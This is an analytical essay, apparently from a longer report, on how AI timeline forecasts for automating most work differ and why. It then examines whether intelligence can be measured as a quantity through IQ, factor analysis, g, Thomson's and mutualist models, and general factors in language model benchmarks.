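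These forecasts are about different events, which explains much of the gap. The heads of AI companies have forecast other events, with other dates. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) and Centrum.cz report several of these forecasts.

| Who, and when they said it | Event | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs gone, unemployment at 10–20% | Between 2026 and 2030 | Could happen, not will happen |
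| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces the work of all software developers | By January 2027 | None reported |
| Mustafa Suleyman, February 2026 | Tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers fully automated | Between February and August 2027 | Tasks, not jobs |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
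| Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | AI has every human cognitive ability | Between 2031 and 2036 | One or two more breakthroughs may be necessary |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2098 | Feasibility, not adoption |

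None of these events is quite the same as AI doing *most* economically useful work. AI Impacts asks about every task or every occupation, so a single job that is hard to automate can delay the date by decades. Someone who expects machines to be able to do 90% of all work by 2035 could truthfully answer 2100.

Looser definitions give much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is too small to be good evidence of views across the whole field.

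Forecasts also depend on the standard of quality. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and over 70% by autumn 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030. Success means "minimally sufficient quality", a lower standard than Epoch applies to its staff. The forecast also leaves out physical work and the difficulty of combining tasks into a whole job.

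### Why AI Impacts' two dates are so far apart

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will be able to do all tasks and occupations. These are the years by which the researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

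The gap has been at least 56 years in every survey. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so individual researchers weren't necessarily contradicting themselves.

As Grace and colleagues point out, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If many respondents expected a war or a ban on AI, this difference could explain part of the gap, but probably not half a century of it. Besides considering examples such as surgeon, people asked about occupations first had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which probably pushed their dates even later.

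In the 2023 survey, the chance of full automation reached 10% by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years. At 50%, the gap was 69 years. The two groups therefore disagreed much less about how early full automation might come than about how long it might take.

Even the format of a question can change the forecast date by many years. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task. It gave the other half fixed years and asked how likely machines were to do every task by each one. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's.

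The published dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. It fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement. Averaging can make the 50% date jump when only a few people change their minds. Suppose 55 of 100 researchers are certain that machines will do every task in 2035 and the other 45 are certain that it will happen in 2100. The average chance passes 50% in 2035. If ten people move from the early group to the late one, the 50% date becomes 2100. Real answers are more spread out, so the jumps are smaller, but 2042 is still not a year that most researchers chose.

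AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of recipients answered, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Their underrepresentation may have made the forecast dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys can also attract people who are optimistic about their field, which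 may have made the dates earlier.

A bigger problem is that the researchers answered in December 2024, ten months before the first results on the Remote Labor Index. Their answers don't show how they would react to a model that completes two in five freelance projects. In the year after the 2022 survey, which came a few months before ChatGPT, the forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier. It could easily have moved again since.

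### What economists expect if AI can do most tasks

Karger and colleagues, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and as cheap and reliable as they are. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer-service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

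This scenario comes close to the claim that AI will soon be *able* to do most economically useful work. On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to either this scenario or a "moderate" one, in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days. However, the typical respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year. The typical respondent also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall mainly because the population is ageing.

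Karger and colleagues told economists to assume the rapid scenario. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, 20 years after machines become better than people at most tasks in that scenario. They attributed about half of the decline, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with the scenario. At 3.5% a year, output doubles in 20 years, whereas in the simple bottleneck model it can rise fivefold if AI does 80% of tasks for free. Slow adoption and shortages of energy and equipment could each explain part of the difference. Some economists may also have found the scenario so strange that they stayed close to familiar growth rates. The economists' answers varied much more under the rapid scenario than without it, so there is a lot of uncertainty around the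 median.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Two economists who agree on when AI will be able to do most work may therefore still disagree by decades about when it will actually do it.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

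The most influential forecasts of an early date come from people who expect AI to speed up AI research. They think companies will first automate programming and then the rest of AI research, and that the automated researchers will quickly build AI that can do other office work. If they are right, current progress in automating accounting, for example, is a poor guide to how long it will take once AI does the research.

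The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already gave 2028 as his median date for the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his co-authors wrote that other team members expected it later and suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

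In December 2025 the group released a new model that forecast an "automated coder" for May 2031, according to Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. An AI system counts as an automated coder when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his own forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August forecast was only slightly earlier.

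On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days after the report, all the AI Futures forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Eli Lifland's median forecast had previously been around 2030.

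The size of this change makes sense if METR's estimate is right. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Their simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

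But these methods share much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 there would be much less reason to expect a superhuman researcher within a year. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Zvi, who is also very worried about AI, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%.

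Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse in real research than these forecasts imply. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. Models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. If so, progress would slow once companies could no longer keep increasing their budgets.

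Naam's figures are most damaging to forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project had already moved away from this method in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had "huge weaknesses". The project's November forecast depends more on how much AI speeds up research, and AI that often fails at longer tasks can still save researchers a lot of time. But to replace the researchers, it would have to do the longer tasks too. If Naam is right that reliability on real work is improving slowly, 2027 looks too early.

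### Dates from the heads of AI companies

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Nothing like this has happened. Garicano notes that US unemployment of 4.1% is lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999. But the forecast period runs until 2030, and low unemployment can hide losses among young office workers, as the payroll data suggest.

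Kahn reports that Amodei made a stronger claim at Davos in January 2026, that half of *all* white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. This would be a much bigger change, because experienced staff far outnumber beginners, but Kahn may have left out "entry-level". Amodei also said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. This is almost certainly wrong, since the year is nearly over and companies still employ many developers.

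Suleyman's deadline hasn't arrived. He predicted that AI would reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks, and also that it would fully automate the tasks of lawyers and accountants. The first may be easier to achieve than the second. For example, a law firm could have excellent AI for drafting contracts and still pay people to check every page.

Amodei and Suleyman both sell AI, so they have an incentive to exaggerate what it will soon do. This can't fully explain early forecasts, because Hassabis has the same incentive as head of Google DeepMind but expects AGI to take five to ten years. He thinks today's systems are "nowhere near" it and still need the ability to learn continually and from only a few examples. His definition is also unusually strict, since it includes the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. AI could do most office work long before it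 met that standard. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start his own company, goes further and says that language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world well enough to predict the consequences of their actions. He also has a commercial interest, because his company is developing an alternative.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction about all human work and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists are the best-known failed forecasts. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) is often cited as another. Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over, and used a statistical model to extend the answers to 702. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.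 In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at what individual workers said they did, and put the figure at 9%. People with the same job title may have very different tasks, and many workers in supposedly automatable occupations spent part of their time on things machines did badly, such as dealing with other people.

The 47% prediction can't fairly be called a failure, because Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could do, not how many people would lose theirs, and their two decades aren't over. Both figures predate language models, which are good at some of the work that Arntz and her colleagues thought would protect people. Estimates of the share of jobs threatened by much the same technology can range from nearly half to less than a tenth, depending on whether one classifies whole occupations or the tasks of individual workers.

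AI researchers' forecasts have sometimes been too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. In 2016 and in its next two surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 18 specific tasks. By 2023 the expected dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three, which suggests that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had been too optimistic.

In mathematics, however, they were far too pessimistic. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in 2023 thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years, until 2050, to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each. Three years later, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is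 written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person took part, so AI may not count as having solved the problem alone, but the 2050 forecast now looks much too late.

Even in 2025, experts disagreed widely about when AI would do most work. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them monthly for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Averaging their answers would have hidden how soon it might happen.

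Because the errors go both ways, adding or subtracting ten years won't correct the next forecast. The recent surprises were mostly in work that is easy to check, such as proofs and benchmark questions. Hinton misjudged how many people employers would still need. Forecasters who predict that AI will do most work have to be right about both what the technology can do and how employers will respond, so I would trust their dates for new abilities more than their dates for lost jobs.

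This is only a tendency in a handful of famous cases. Simon's mistake doesn't fit it, because he was wrong about the machines themselves.

Some of the boldest forecasts can soon be checked easily. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the AI Futures Project will have got its most important date wrong. Its forecast for white-collar work, a 35% to 65% chance, is harder to refute because it is compatible with either outcome.

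## Whether human intelligence is a quantity

The argument that people could lose control of AI starts from the claim that intelligence is a quantity and that a system can keep gaining more of it. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether intelligence is a quantity, mostly using tests of people. They have often treated three different claims as one.

1. Some people are more intelligent than others, so one can rank them.
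2. Differences in intelligence have a size, so one gap can be larger than another.
3. Intelligence has a true zero, so one person can be twice as intelligent as another.

Someone can accept a ranking by intelligence without accepting that the differences or ratios between ranks mean anything. The argument about lost control doesn't require "twice as intelligent" to be meaningful, but a phrase like "far above the human level" suggests that differences have a size.

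### Ranks, intervals and ratios

In the 1930s a committee of British scientists spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness, and they never agreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that they had been arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed classifying scales by the ways one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

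| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that preserve it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, the size of differences and a true zero | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, temperature in kelvins |

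A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same days are 68 and 50 degrees. But the step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on both scales. Temperature ratios are meaningful only on a scale that starts at absolute zero, such as the Kelvin scale, where the warmer day is about 3.5% hotter.

Stevens listed intelligence scales as ordinal, but later in the same article he wrote that they are meant to approximate interval scales, and that nobody needs to define zero intelligence. He apparently remained unsure, because his 1959 table, reprinted in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists "standard scores", the family that includes IQ, under interval scales with a question mark.

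### What an IQ score is

To turn test results into IQs, psychologists give the test to a large sample of people, rank them, and assign each rank the score it would have on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Somebody who does better than 84% of people of the same age gets 115, and somebody who does better than 98% gets about 130. IQs follow a bell curve because of this conversion, so their distribution isn't evidence that intelligence follows one.

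An IQ of 140 is therefore not twice an IQ of 70. If psychologists had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would have scores of 767 and 300.

Whether differences in IQ have a meaningful size is harder to decide. Here are three imaginary people on three scales.

| Person | IQ | Share of people they outscore | People per person who scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|
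| Ana | 100 | 50% | 2 |
| Ben | 120 | 91% | 11 |
| Carla | 135 | 99% | 102 |

Ana, Ben and Carla are in the same order in all three columns. The gap between Ana and Ben is larger than the gap between Ben and Carla in IQ points (20 versus 15) but smaller in rarity (9 versus 91). If ranks are all we have, there is no fact about which gap is larger.

The order of two averages can also reverse. Ana and Carla have an average IQ of 117.5, slightly below that of two people like Ben, but their average rarity is higher, at 52 compared with 11. This is why Stevens warned against calculating means from ordinal scales, although he admitted that psychologists often got useful results by doing so.

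Height roughly follows a bell curve because many small influences add up, and intelligence may well do the same. To check this, we would need a way to measure intelligence that doesn't already assume the curve.

A score built from ranks also can't show how far a machine has surpassed the best person, whose rank among eight billion people corresponds to an IQ of about 195. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to build a better scale from the difficulty of problems. In the simplest version, a problem that 10% of the world's population can solve is at level 1, one that 1% can solve is at level 2, and so on. They treat these levels as a ratio scale, with zero for problems that everyone can solve. But that zero depends on who is alive and what they learned at school, so it isn't a complete absence of ability in the way that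 zero metres is an absence of length.

### Michell's objection

The psychologist Joel Michell thinks psychologists have never found out whether intelligence can be measured. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) separates the task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the task of building a procedure to estimate it. Psychologists went straight to the second task. Stevens made this easier by defining measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology*, points out that social security numbers would be measurements of people under this definition.

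In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, Michell (2000) called psychometrics pathological because its practitioners had left its basic hypothesis untested and then ignored the omission. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) added that psychologists had reasons not to examine the hypothesis too closely, since measurement helped their subject count as a science and win research grants. These motives don't show that the hypothesis is false, and Michell doesn't claim to know that it is.

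A quantity needs more structure than an order does, because its amounts have to add up. A five-metre rod is as long as a three-metre rod and a two-metre rod laid end to end. Nobody knows what it would mean to add one person's intelligence to another's in this way. Michell accepts that psychological theories can sometimes explain why one question is harder than another. But no theory explains what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability.

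Conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed in the 1960s, is an indirect test for addition. Suppose that Ben solves hard puzzles more often than Ana solves medium ones. His lead over her then more than makes up for the step from medium to hard. Suppose also that Carla solves medium puzzles more often than Ben solves easy ones, so her lead over him more than makes up for the step from easy to medium. If leads and steps add up, Carla must solve hard puzzles more often than Ana solves easy ones.

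The comparisons in this example show only which of two success rates is higher, but the conclusion depends on addition. Carla's failing the test would show that ability and difficulty do not combine by simple addition. Passing would be some evidence that they do, although there is an endless series of more complicated tests of the same type. Michell complained in 2008 that researchers had worked out only the two simplest.

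### The Rasch model and the history of temperature

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede that Michell is right about older test theory, which makes almost no claims that data could refute. They defend newer models, such as one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a person has ability *a* and a question has difficulty *d*, the model gives the chance of a correct answer as

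e^(a − d) / (1 + e^(a − d))

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. Because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, the model resembles conjoint measurement with chance added. Researchers routinely compare such models with test results and reject those that fit badly. But they can't separately test the assumption that ability is a quantity, since the model also assumes, for instance, that the questions all depend on a single ability. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists hardly ever test a hypothesis in isolation.

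Michell (2004) objected that the claim to measure depends entirely on what the model assumes about errors. Suppose psychologists could remove every distraction and lucky guess, so that Ana always solved the first six puzzles in a series and never the seventh, while Ben always solved the first eight and never the ninth. Ben would clearly be better, but the results wouldn't show by how much. Better data make measurements more precise in other sciences, but here even perfect data would leave only a ranking.

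I find this paradox less damaging than Michell does, because some of the variation may be a real feature of how people think. The Elo ratings of chess players use essentially the same formula as the Rasch model, and would also break down if the stronger player won every game. Stronger players sometimes lose, so a 100-point lead means the same win rate anywhere on the scale. But this is a fact about results, and doesn't show that the stronger player has a certain amount more chess skill. A Rasch scale can similarly give differences in ability a useful size without showing that ability is a quantity.

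Both sides can also learn from the history of temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The first instruments, around 1600, showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. Later instrument makers marked two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Thermometers with different liquids can give the same readings at both fixed points but different readings in between, and nobody could tell which was right without already having a reliable thermometer.

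Physicists gradually got out of this circle. They mixed hot and cold water in known amounts to see which thermometer gave the expected result, and checked which types agreed best with one another. In 1848 Lord Kelvin proposed defining temperature through the theory of heat engines, so that it wouldn't depend on any particular liquid. So although psychologists began by ranking people, they might eventually do more. But the physicists succeeded because they had a theory of what heat does, and Michell complains that psychologists have no comparable theory of ability.

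### How factor analysis finds a general factor

Intelligence tests, like thermometers, broadly agree with one another. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Researchers have since found the same pattern for nearly every pair of mental tests, and call it the positive manifold. Spearman suggested that it had a single cause, general intelligence, which he abbreviated to *g*. He looked for it with a method that developed into factor analysis.

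The method starts from correlations between test scores. A correlation runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one, or down to −1 if high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. The correlations here are invented.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
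| Memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

1. Look for one number per test, called its loading, such that multiplying the loadings of two tests gives their correlation. Here 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 work. For vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
2. Subtract these products from the actual correlations. In this table nothing is left over, so one factor accounts for all of them.
3. Square each loading to get the share of the differences in that test's scores that goes with the factor. The shares are 64%, 49%, 36% and 25%, with an average of 43.5%.

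In Spearman's early data, *g* accounted for almost all of the correlation between tests, which he took as support for a single cause. Larger sets of tests showed correlations that *g* did not fully account for. Two verbal tests, for example, usually correlate more strongly than *g* alone would predict. Psychologists therefore added factors for narrower abilities, and most now use a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

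*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which applies the same methods to AI benchmarks, reports that *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. *g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) puts the usual figure at around a third. Some of this disagreement may come from differences in method. Krakauer's figure is for principal component analysis, which doesn't separate what tests share from what is specific to each. That method would give 57% for the invented table instead of 43.5%.

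The general factor, *g*, is useful for prediction. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, people with higher *g* tend to do better at school and work, earn more, and live longer. But factor analysis doesn't supply the missing unit. It usually treats test scores as if they were on an interval scale, and a person's *g* score only shows how far they are above or below the sample average. If everyone's test scores doubled, their *g* scores would stay the same.

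### Thomson's overlapping elements

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, realised in 1914 that Spearman's correlations didn't require a common cause. Tests could also correlate if each used many small mental elements and shared some of them with other tests. In a simple example, there are six independent elements, A to F, so having a lot of one doesn't make a person more likely to have a lot of another. A person's score on a test is the sum of the three elements it uses.

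| Test | Elements |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, D, F |
| 4 | C, E, F |

Each of the four tests depends on three elements, and any two tests share exactly one. If the elements vary equally, every pair of tests has a correlation of one third. Factor analysis then produces a general factor on which each test has a loading of 0.58. This factor reproduces all the correlations exactly and accounts for 33% of the variation, even though no element affects more than two tests.

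Shalizi did this on a larger scale. He invented 2,766 independent abilities and had a computer assign them at random to 11 tests, as many as there are in a widely used IQ test. He then generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people. A single factor accounted for 47.8% of the variation in the scores, and the data passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variation on average.

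In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman, arguing that Thomson's elements are themselves pieces of general ability because each can contribute to any test, so Thomson has only cut *g* into small parts. This is a fair criticism of Thomson's claim that chance alone explains the correlations, since Thomson has to assume that the elements overlap and help on many tests. It applies less well to the six-element example, where each element helps on only two tests. Tredoux also asks how the mind would recruit and coordinate the right elements for a task, which Thomson never explained.

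In 2009 Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived Thomson's idea in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. In a follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, they found it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply very different things about the brain. In principle, better tests could tell them apart. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that if Thomson is right, tests that each measure only one element should not correlate with each other. In the example, a test of A alone and a test of F alone would have a correlation of zero. But nobody seems to know how to build such tests for people.

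### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from explanations and so gets better at reasoning, which in turn helps the child work out what unfamiliar words mean. Abilities that begin unrelated can become correlated this way.

In a simple version with two abilities, each child has separate starting potentials for vocabulary and reasoning. Each ability ends up at its own potential plus 30% of the final level of the other ability. A child with a potential of 10 in both reaches 14.3 in both. A second child with a potential of 13 in vocabulary and 10 in reasoning reaches 17.6 and 15.3. She reasons better than the first child even though they had the same potential for reasoning. Across many children whose two potentials are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities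 would correlate at 0.55.

Mutualism also differs from Thomson's theory in what it implies about teaching. If abilities support one another's growth, teaching a child more words should eventually improve her reasoning. On Thomson's theory, learning the words would help only with tests that use the same elements. On Spearman's, it needn't help with reasoning unless it raised *g*.

### Gould, Carroll and the charge of reification

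In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He pointed out that researchers can describe the same correlations in different ways. Suppose verbal tests correlate strongly with one another, as do spatial tests, but the two groups correlate weakly with each other. One description has a general factor and a second factor that separates verbal from spatial tests. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred one verbal and one spatial factor, with no dominant general factor. Gould concluded that *g* couldn't be a real thing in the head if a researcher could make it vanish by choosing different factors.

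John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 400 sets of test data, replied in a 1995 review of the book that Gould had misunderstood how psychologists use the method. He argued that researchers treat factors as hypotheses about why people differ, much as physicists use concepts like force, and don't have to believe that *g* is an object in the brain. The technical reply is that Thurstone's description doesn't get rid of *g*. If people who are good at verbal tests also tend to be good at spatial ones, the verbal and spatial factors correlate, and a factor analysis of those factors produces *g* again.

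Carroll was right that the general factor is hard to get rid of. It keeps reappearing because abilities are positively correlated, a pattern that Thomson and van der Maas also predict. Gould's warning therefore still applies to anyone who concludes from these correlations alone that *g* is a single cause.

### Shalizi and his critics

Shalizi's essay gives that warning a mathematical form. If all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another, there must be a general factor that correlates positively with each of them. That factor will usually describe a large share of the variation, too. When he generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, a single factor described 47% of the variation on average. He also suspects circularity, because psychologists accept new intelligence tests partly because they correlate with the old ones. In his first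 random example, dropping the one test that fitted badly raised the factor's share from 56% to 68%.

The pseudonymous blogger Dalliard answered him in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*. The strongest argument in the reply is that *g* appears even in tests whose designers weren't looking for it or didn't believe in it. The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson test was meant to measure separate abilities, yet all 29 of its parts correlated positively with one another, and Carroll found a large general factor in the results. A study of twins and their families used 42 tests from three IQ batteries, and all 861 correlations between the tests were positive. Jean Piaget had no interest in ranking children, but the tasks he invented to study their development also give a general factor that closely matches the one from IQ tests.

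This evidence makes it hard to believe that the positive manifold results mainly from how psychologists choose tests, though it doesn't show what causes the manifold. Dalliard cites research in which the general factors from different batteries were nearly identical, and says that Thomson's theory would predict otherwise. But under that theory, if each battery used most of the same elements, the batteries' total scores would also rank people in nearly the same order.

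Dalliard also attacks Thomson's model as an account of the mind. But Shalizi said explicitly that he wasn't offering it as one, as a commenter objected in a forum discussion of *g, a Statistical Myth*. He meant it as a counterexample, and he admits that his simulated data fit a single factor better than real intelligence tests do. The same commenter would have found Shalizi more convincing if he had also presented a believable theory of thinking without anything like *g*.

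### A summary of scores or a cause of them

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain it. Candidates for that capacity have included Spearman's "mental energy", mental processing speed, and a particular brain network. Thomson's theory and mutualism include psychometric *g* but not psychological *g*.

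Cars also have a general factor. When Shalizi applied factor analysis to ten features of different models, the main factor correlated with higher price, weight, length and engine size, and with worse fuel economy. One could call it bigness. It summarizes the features well and helps to predict a car's price. But an engineer can't make the engine larger by increasing the car's bigness. She can only change the parts, and the bigness changes as a result.

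If *g* is a cause, improving it should improve performance on every test that depends on it. If it is a summary, a person can raise it by getting better at a few things without improving at anything else, as a decathlete can raise her total by practising only the pole vault. Test scores collected at one time can't easily distinguish these possibilities, so a century of factor analysis hasn't settled the matter.

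A summary of how people differ may also be a poor guide to how anything improves. Cato Unbound's *The Fundamental Intuition* (2007) reports that James Flynn, known for showing that IQ scores rose from one generation to the next, had no objection to using *g* to compare individuals but did not think it suited to changes over time. The essay rejects *g* for comparing individuals too.

Whether *g* is a cause hardly matters for ranking people or predicting their exam results, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a more intelligent machine would be better at nearly everything. If a single capacity produces human abilities, a machine might have more of it. But if *g* only summarizes correlations between people's abilities, machines needn't share those correlations. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than any person but can't define a word.

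## Single scales for comparing AI systems

A language model that is good at school mathematics is usually good at history and programming too, so researchers have tried to place all models on one scale. The two best-known scales give very different impressions of progress. The best models have gained a steady number of points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since late 2024, while they have improved exponentially on METR's time horizon. Most of this difference comes from the choice of unit.

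### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed models' test scores the way psychologists analyze people's IQ test scores. They took 3,862 models from a public database, removed near-copies to leave 591, and compared their scores on 12 tests of subjects such as arithmetic, history, medicine and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

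Some of this strength comes from the tests, which were all verbal, whereas human IQ tests usually include spatial puzzles. Half of the language model tests also had 300 questions or more, so luck had little effect on their scores. But even the verbal parts of a widely used human IQ test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60, while the six shortest language model tests still correlated at 0.63. So the models' abilities do seem to correlate more strongly than people's.

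Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor is intelligence or achievement. A student who has memorised enough material can do well in every subject and still be unable to solve an unfamiliar problem. The 12 tests included no good measure of how models handle unfamiliar problems, so the results can't settle the question.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' results on ten popular benchmarks. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They also gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. The combined score correlated strongly with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks (0.86), but the score on one test, a set of visual puzzles, had almost no correlation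 with that average (0.09). Ten models are too few to put much weight on either correlation, but a wider choice of tests might well produce a weaker general factor.

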